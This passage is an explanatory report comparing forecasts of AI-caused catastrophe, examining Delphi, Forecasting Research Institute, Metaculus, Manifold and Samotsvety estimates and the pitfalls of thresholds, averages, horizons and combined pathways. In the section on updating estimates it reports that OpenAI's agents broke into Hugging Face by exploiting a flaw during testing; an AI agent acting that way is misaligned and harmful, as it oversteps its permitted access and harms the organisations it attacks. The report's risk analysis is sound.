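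The simulated experts are a bigger problem. On the one model where a comparison is possible, their probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. But their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and the increase in total risk they implied could be less than a tenth of the human figure. They also sometimes gave a lower risk for more capable AI. Eight of the nine results may therefore be far too low.

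Two of those results, for espionage by a leading state and for ransomware against large companies, even show AI reducing the risk. The simulated experts argued that current tools would hinder skilled attackers, which is possible. Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause. For some inputs, the baseline allowed for rare, very high values, and the simulated experts replaced it with a narrow range around the typical value. If an attack usually costs 1 million dollars but has a 5% chance of costing 100 million, its average cost is about 6 million. An estimator who writes "about 1 million" lowers that average by five sixths, even if they don't believe attacks have become less severe.

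The models also assume that attackers can get past every safeguard and that defenders don't adapt. Both assumptions raise the estimates. A forecast would have to account for how often criminals obtain unrestricted AI and how quickly companies repair their software, perhaps with AI.

Even a perfect version of the models wouldn't answer the Delphi question, because they estimate expected loss rather than the chance that losses pass a threshold. An expected loss of a billion dollars a year could mean losing a billion every year or a 1% chance each year of losing 100 billion, and only the second involves a catastrophic attack. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method captures such extremes poorly and that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance of exceeding a given loss.

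### Forecasts from 2026

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do 100 billion dollars of damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. Forecasters most often named cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure as the most likely cause, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems. Deliberate human weaponisation of AI ranked lower, level with transport accidents.

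Experts and superforecasters both gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031. Multiplying the medians gives about 16% for experts and 18% for superforecasters. The Delphi panel gave a higher probability, 21.0%, to weapons and cyberattacks alone, for a slightly shorter period and with a death threshold 20,000 times higher. Part of the gap may come from comparing medians with a mean. The wording probably matters too, because the institute asked about a single event, so forecasters could not add up five years of ordinary cybercrime to reach $100 billion, as some of the Delphi experts apparently did.

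For ordinary cybercrime, the institute asked separately about losses reported to the FBI, which came to nearly 21 billion dollars in 2025. These are the median expert's forecasts, in billions of dollars:

| Year | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 25 | 31 |
| 2028 | 35 | 50 |
| 2031 | 46 | 70 |

By 2031, losses with rapid progress would be 52% higher than with slow progress, and the experts saw a one-in-four chance that they would reach $93 billion or more. If the missing years are filled in with straight lines, the difference between the two columns adds up to about $70 billion from 2026 to 2030. That covers only losses reported by victims in the United States, so the worldwide difference would almost certainly pass $100 billion. An expert who adds up losses over several years could therefore expect faster AI progress alone to cause a "catastrophe".

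However, much of that money would count as fraud in the Delphi study, because many of the forecasters expected deception through deepfakes and personalised messages to drive the increase. The institute's summary includes a forecast for cybercrime but none for biological attacks.

### Chemical, nuclear and autonomous weapons

None of these studies gives a probability for AI-enabled chemical, radiological, nuclear or autonomous weapons. The 2026 survey comes closest. Its forecasters considered military systems a fairly likely cause of a major event, but they were ranking causes, and the threshold for a major event was 50 deaths. The 2022 tournament's forecasts for nuclear weapons don't isolate AI's share of the risk. Chin gives no numbers for the CBRN pathway and works through only the biological case in detail.

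The estimates for biological weapons would be a poor substitute for separate estimates of other weapons. A chemical agent doesn't spread from one victim to the next, so a small group would find it far harder to kill a million people with one than with a pathogen. To make a nuclear weapon, a group needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which a chatbot can't supply. The more plausible nuclear danger is that AI gives a government bad advice or a false warning in a crisis, which a model of terrorists acquiring laboratory skills doesn't cover. Armies already use autonomous weapons, so an estimate for those would have to start from the chance of a war and then work out how many of the deaths would be due to AI.

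The Delphi experts had to include all of these in their 21.0% estimate, so these studies can't be used to check it for most of the weapons named in the experts' category.

### Moving the two estimates

Since the experts gave their last answers, Active Site has published its trial and OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face. An expert answering again today should adjust for both, in opposite directions and by different amounts.

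The break-in is fairly direct evidence about what AI can do, because having the skill for a cyberattack is nearly the same as being able to carry one out. An AI agent that can find and exploit a flaw in a test can do so against a real company, at almost no extra cost and on many targets at once. The agents got through the steps that have the lowest success rates without AI in the ransomware model, and did so against an organisation with professional engineers. That should raise an expert's estimates for the chance of success and probably for the number of attempts. It is much weaker evidence about damage, since the intrusion came nowhere near costing 100 billion dollars. The researchers' rule puts the break-in under dangerous capabilities, but it also matters for weapons and cyberattacks because criminals might direct similar agents on purpose.

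Causing harm with a biological weapon takes a lot of physical work after the AI has given its answer. Someone has to obtain materials, keep cells alive and repeat failed experiments, and the trial measured some of that work. One Delphi expert had listed help for novices with CBRN weapons as a reason to fear extreme outcomes. The trial gives that expert some reason to lower the estimate, but only slightly, because it had few successes and its models are more than a year old. The 65 forecasters who saw the results cut their median estimate by a third, which seems about right for one small study.

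A single figure for both kinds of attack would conceal these changes. In the earlier example, five out of six experts answered 5%, and the sixth, who added up all cybercrime, answered 100%. Suppose each 5% consisted of 4 percentage points for cyberattacks and 1 for biological weapons, and the five experts now double their estimate for cyberattacks and cut their estimate for biological weapons by a third. Their combined answers rise to about 8.7%, the sixth expert's stays at 100% because it can't go higher, and the mean rises from 21% to 24%. A newspaper would report that the danger from AI weapons and cyberattacks had grown, although all five had become less worried about biological weapons.

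The biological estimate could easily go back up. In Parry and colleagues' second survey, forecasters expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. But forecasters have underestimated AI in biology once before, on the virology test.

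## Comparing surveys and combining pathways

Published estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe run from 0.01% to more than 60%, so the Delphi panel's 21% can look high or low depending on which survey it is compared with. Much of that range comes from differences in the questions rather than disagreement about AI.

### Six things to match

A reader comparing two estimates should first find out six things about each:

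1. what has to happen, in deaths, money or anything else;
2. the period within which it has to happen;
3. what respondents had to assume about the world in the meantime;
4. what makes a disaster AI's doing;
5. who answered;
6. how the organisers combined the answers.

Estimates can change greatly with the threshold for harm. *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*, a question on the forecasting website Metaculus, has a median answer of 25% for a malfunction that kills at least 1,000 people or does at least $200 billion of damage. According to *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a blog post that compares such forecasts, Metaculus users gave 80% when the threshold was 100 deaths or $1 billion. The questions also need to define "damage". A commenter on the post asked whether the roughly trillion-dollar effect on technology companies when the AI model DeepSeek went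 viral would count. The post's author replied that most of the questions ruled it out, but two did not.

Rules for attributing a disaster to AI differ just as much. The Metaculus question excludes disasters that somebody ordered an AI system to cause and those that happened because people failed to monitor the system. A market on Manifold, a betting site that mainly uses play money, includes misuse. Its users gave a 32% chance of AI causing a million deaths or $100 billion in damage before 2030. Samotsvety (2024), a forecasting group, counted each event under every cause that fit. If somebody used an AI-invented biological weapon in a third world war, the deaths would count under AI, biological weapons and world war.

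Readers can easily overlook whether an average is a mean or a median. IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024) reported that AI researchers gave an "average estimate of 5%" for extinction in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. That was the median, and the mean for the same question was 16.2%. Comparing the 5% with the Delphi panel's mean of 21.5% would make the two groups look further apart than they are.

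Some results can't be compared in this way because they aren't probabilities. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that most national security experts in a survey saw the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe as at or above the level they would tolerate to keep pursuing global AI leadership. That majority would include someone who puts the risk at 1% and would accept 0.5%, but not someone who puts it at 20% and would accept 30%.

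The table covers the main surveys and forecasts, starting with the mildest outcomes.

| Estimate | Outcome | Period | Assumed scenario | Link to AI | Respondents | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, harm event: 62% | 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2026 to 2050 | None | "AI-driven" event | AI experts | Median |
| Metaculus: 25% | 1,000 deaths or $200 billion | Before 2032 | None | AI malfunction only | 36 website users | Median |
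| Manifold: 32% | 1 million deaths or $100 billion | Before 2030 | None | "Directly attributable to AI", including misuse | Bettors | Market price |
| Saeri and colleagues, dangerous capabilities: 21.5% | Over 1 million deaths, $100 billion, or comparable intangible harm | 2025 to 2030 | No additional AI safeguards | Harm from one of 24 categories | Up to 120 AI risk specialists | Mean |
| Samotsvety: 10% | Over 1 million direct deaths in one year | 2024 to 2034 | None | AI, even if other causes also fit | Six forecasters | Geometric mean of odds |
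| Forecasting Research Institute, global catastrophe: 10% | Over 10% of humanity die within five years | 2026 to 2100 | Rapid AI progress by 2030 | "Directly caused by AI" | AI experts | Median |
| 2022 tournament: 0.35% and 0.01% | Over 10% of humanity die within five years | 2022 to 2030 | None | AI as the cause | Specialists and superforecasters | Medians |
| AI Impacts, 2023: 5% | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No deadline | None | "Future AI advances" | 1,321 AI researchers | Median |

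The percentages mostly fall as the outcome gets worse. The two rows from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey show this most clearly, because the same panel answered both questions. The panel's median estimate was 62% for a harm event by 2050. For a global catastrophe by the same date, the median was 5% if AI progresses rapidly and 1% if it progresses slowly.

### Matching two estimates by hand

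Using the same type of average and the same time period can remove some of the differences between surveys. The six Samotsvety forecasters who answered the question about AI gave 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. The geometric mean of their odds is equivalent to 9.7%, but the ordinary mean, which Saeri and colleagues report, is 17%. Their forecasts also covered ten years. If each forecaster assumed the same risk every year, their five-year estimates would range from 0.5% to 23%, with a mean of about 9%.

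The two corrections nearly cancel out, and 9% is a better figure than 10% to compare with the panel's 21.5%. The remaining differences can't be corrected by arithmetic. Samotsvety's forecasters counted only deaths, considered every route from AI to mass death instead of one, and answered a year earlier. The panel's probability of mass death could just as well be lower than 9%, though a reader who knows the Delphi result only from the opening of Axios' article, about harm that "could kill millions", would conclude that the panel was more than twice as worried about mass death as Samotsvety.

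### From five years to the end of the century

The same method can stretch the Delphi figure to a longer horizon. If the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities is the same every year, then 21.5% over five years means a yearly chance of

1 − (1 − 0.215)^(1/5) = 4.7%.

There are fifteen five-year periods in 75 years, so the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2100 would be

1 − 0.785^15 = 97%.

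The Delphi panel's experts estimated risk over five years in which nobody adds AI-specific safeguards. Extending their estimates to 2100 makes them look almost certain of disaster next to the Forecasting Research Institute's 10%, but they made no such prediction. A world that had just suffered a catastrophe would be unlikely to leave its safeguards unchanged for another seventy years. AI itself will also change, which could raise or lower the yearly risk.

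Averaging the answers before extending the period causes a further error. In the earlier example of ten experts, eight answered 5% and two answered 85%, for a mean of 21%. Extending that mean to 75 years gives 97%. Extending each expert's answer first gives 54% for the eight and almost 100% for the two, for a mean of 63%. The first result is too high because it treats all ten experts as if they had answered 21%, when eight of them gave a much lower estimate.

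Part of the 97% is plausible, though, because a single loss of 100 billion dollars involving AI is enough, and most people would probably expect at least one in 75 years. Inflation alone makes the threshold easier to reach. At 3% a year, 100 billion dollars in 2100 would buy about what 11 billion buys today. The Metaculus question avoids this by using 2021 dollars. The result sounds absurd only if "catastrophe" means the collapse of civilisation, which suggests that the 21.5% isn't comparable with forecasts of collapse.

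Forecasters who give estimates for several dates reveal whether they think the yearly risk is constant. For a global catastrophe caused by AI, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave these probabilities:

| AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

With rapid progress, the yearly risk implied by these figures is about 0.2% until 2050 and about 0.1% afterwards. Extending the 1% for 2030 at a constant rate would give 15% by 2100, compared with the experts' 10%. For the specialists in the 2022 tournament, the same method gives too low a figure. Their 0.35% by 2030 would become about 3% by 2100, but their median was 12%. Assuming a constant rate can therefore give a figure that is too high or too low, and we can only tell which from a second estimate for a later date.

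### A forecast with a condition attached

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey defined a global catastrophe as a disaster that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert puts the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 10% and the chance of one from any cause at 15%. Rapid progress means that AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, while slow progress means that it is only a capable assistant by then.

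The 10% is therefore a conditional probability. To get an overall estimate, one has to weight the scenarios by how likely they are. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, experts gave 23% to rapid progress and 28% to slow progress, which leaves 49% for a moderate scenario. If the risk with moderate progress lies somewhere between the other two, the overall chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is

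between 0.23 × 10% + 0.77 × 2% = 3.8% and 0.72 × 10% + 0.28 × 2% = 7.8%.

Both are below the 10% that a headline would use.

However, these weights may not be probabilities. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) points out that the institute asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for events. An expert who is certain of moderate progress, but expects a fifth of her colleagues to call it rapid, should answer 20% for rapid. The institute later corrected its description of the answers. The critic also objects that even the slow scenario comes close to human-level AI. If so, the 2% doesn't apply to a world where progress stalls, and the true overall figure could be lower.

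### Risk from AI and risk that involves AI

The institute also calculated AI's share of the danger by dividing each expert's probability of an AI catastrophe by their probability of a catastrophe from any cause. The median ratio was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress. Dividing the two published medians would be less reliable, although for rapid progress it also gives 67% (10% divided by 15%).

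*Probability of AI-caused disaster* combines Metaculus users' answers to similar questions. The users put the chance that the world's population will fall by at least 10% within five years at some point this century at 33%, and the chance that AI would be the main cause if that happens at 40%. Multiplying the two gives 13%, close to the institute's 10%. The two sources differ much more on other causes, which account for about 20 percentage points in the Metaculus figures and five in the institute's.

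It can be hard to tell whether AI is the cause of a risk. Vasco Grilo raised this problem in a June 2026 comment on Slattery's (2026) forum post announcing the Delphi study. He wondered how much the panel's probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk instead of just AI. If they hardly changed, he suggested, AI might only have become associated with the risks, because people are building it into practically everything, rather than having increased them.

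Suppose an expert sees a 6% chance of a war that kills more than a million people by 2030. She expects every army to use AI by then, so any such war would involve it. Without AI, she would put the chance at 5%. She could truthfully say that the risk of a catastrophic war involving AI is 6%, or that AI adds one percentage point. The Delphi study's wording allows both answers, and so do some of the other questions. One Samotsvety forecaster counted AI-powered wars and calculated

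0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 40%,

where 0.4 is the chance of superintelligent AI within ten years, and 0.7 and 0.2 are the chances of a million deaths with and without it. Another forecaster in the group wasn't sure whether wars caused by AI counted.

Grilo's question would be a useful addition to the Delphi study, but it would not show how much of the risk AI causes. If the panel had given 21% for AI and 22% for all sources, AI could cause nearly all of the risk or just be involved in nearly all of it. To find out which, researchers would have to ask how large the total risk would be in a world with less AI.

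The Forecasting Research Institute's scenarios come fairly close to that. With slow progress, experts put the risk from AI at 2% and AI's share of the total risk at 30%, which suggests a total of about 7%. With rapid progress, the total is 15%, so the experts seem to believe that faster AI progress roughly doubles the risk of a global catastrophe. The risk they don't attribute to AI is about five percentage points in both scenarios. If they had merely relabelled old dangers as AI dangers, AI's share would have grown without any change in the total. This evidence is rough, because the 7% comes from dividing one median by another, but it counts against Grilo's suggestion, at least for disasters on this scale.

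The 67% still depends on how experts attribute catastrophes to AI. The institute reports that experts who gave AI a large share found it hard to imagine a catastrophe in which AI played no part, while those who gave it a small share considered the main non-AI dangers substantial risks. Two such experts could make the same predictions about wars and pandemics and still report different shares.

### "Within an order of magnitude"

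Saeri and colleagues write that their panel's judgments were "broadly consistent with estimates from forecasting platforms within an order of magnitude". They cite the Metaculus question about AI malfunctions, where the median is 25%. That is close to the panel's 21.5%, but the two questions differ on most of the six points.

The Metaculus question has a death threshold a thousand times lower, which makes the outcome more likely, but a damage threshold twice as high. It also allows more time. Assuming a constant rate from September 2025, a 25% chance before 2032 corresponds to about 20% over five years. Metaculus also publishes a mean of 30.5%, which is the better match for the panel's mean.

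The biggest difference is that the Metaculus question excludes deliberate misuse. That rules out nearly everything in the Delphi category of weapons and cyberattacks, so the Metaculus figure can't confirm the 21.0%. The question overlaps with dangerous capabilities only where the harm comes from misalignment or failure. The panel's estimate of about 17% for misalignment is probably the closest counterpart and is also near 20%. But the match is poor confirmation, since one group was considering a thousand deaths and the other a million.

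An order of magnitude is also a generous margin for a figure this high. Any estimate from 2.1% to 100% is within a factor of ten of 21%, so the claim would still have been true if Metaculus users had said 3% or 95%. And one question with 36 forecasters is a narrow basis for a statement about forecasting platforms in general.

The Manifold market would have been a better choice. It has the same thresholds for deaths and money as the Delphi study, counts misuse, and closes within a year of the study's horizon. Its 32% covers all AI disasters, so it should be, and is, higher than the panel's figure for any one pathway. Prices on the site deserve some caution, however. In a related series of markets, an AI disaster that kills at least 10,000 people had a higher probability (56%) than one that kills at least 1,000 (55%), which is inconsistent because any disaster that meets the higher threshold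 also meets the lower one. Most of those markets had fewer than 15 traders.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that estimates from forecasting tournaments were much lower, at 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. The panel's 21.5% is about 60 times the higher figure and more than 2,000 times the lower one, so the claim of rough agreement fails for the tournaments on a direct comparison. Saeri and colleagues attribute the difference to the tournament organisers' much stricter definition of catastrophe, which required about 800 million deaths instead of one million.

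That explanation is plausible for the specialists. An expert could give both 21.5% for the Delphi outcome and 0.35% for the tournament outcome without contradiction if she thought about one in 60 of the Delphi catastrophes would kill a tenth of humanity. One in 60 may be too high, since many of those catastrophes would be purely financial. The superforecasters' 0.01% requires a ratio of about one in 2,000, which is possible but harder to judge.

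However, the tournament figures would also be consistent with a Delphi result of 2%, which would match the specialists' estimate if one in six catastrophes were extreme enough. Because the comparison allows both 2% and 21.5%, it doesn't show that the panel was even roughly right.

### Adding pathways together

Even perfectly matched estimates for single pathways would not give the total risk from AI. For the two leading pathways, the chance of at least one catastrophe could be anywhere from 21.5% to 42.5%, with 38% if they are independent. With more pathways the range becomes enormous. The panel gave at least 10% to 18 of the 24 categories, and eighteen independent risks of exactly 10% would give

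1 − 0.9^18 = 85%.

Saeri and colleagues reject such sums, partly because the outcomes are likely to be correlated. For example, suppose there is a 20% chance that safeguards fail everywhere, in which case each of the eighteen catastrophes has a 50% chance of happening. Otherwise, none can happen. Each risk is still 10%, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is now 20% instead of 85%.

Disagreement between experts has a similar effect. If half the panel gave 20% to each of the eighteen risks and the other half gave 0%, every average would be 10%. If the risks were independent, the first half would put the chance of at least one catastrophe at 98% and the other half at 0%, for an average of 49%. The calculation that starts from the averages again gives 85%. The typical panellist also claimed expertise in only eight or nine categories, so few recorded a view on all eighteen.

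Samotsvety's forecasts have the same problem on a smaller scale. The probabilities for all its causes, from war (23%) and natural pandemics (22%) to asteroids (0.02%), add up to about 98%. But this total counts world war twice, once on its own and once as part of war. If that duplicate were removed and all the other causes were independent, the chance of at least one calamity would be about 61%.

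Researchers could avoid all of this by asking directly how likely AI is to cause at least one catastrophic outcome by 2030. Every panellist could answer, whatever their specialism, and researchers could compare the result with the Manifold market. They could also identify any expert whose total was lower than their highest figure for a single category. They would have to choose whether to ask before or after showing the list of categories, since reading 24 descriptions of possible harm would probably raise the estimates.

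The same question about only two categories would measure their overlap. If the panel had given 30% for at least one catastrophe from dangerous capabilities or from weapons and cyberattacks, the overlap would be

21.5% + 21.0% − 30% = 12.5%.

Researchers would still need to ask whether the overlap consists of single disasters that fit both categories or of two separate disasters in the same five years. Suppose governments prevented every catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks. If the overlap consists of single disasters, this would prevent those too, and the remaining risk would be 9%. If it consists of separate disasters, the risk from dangerous capabilities would still be 21.5%.
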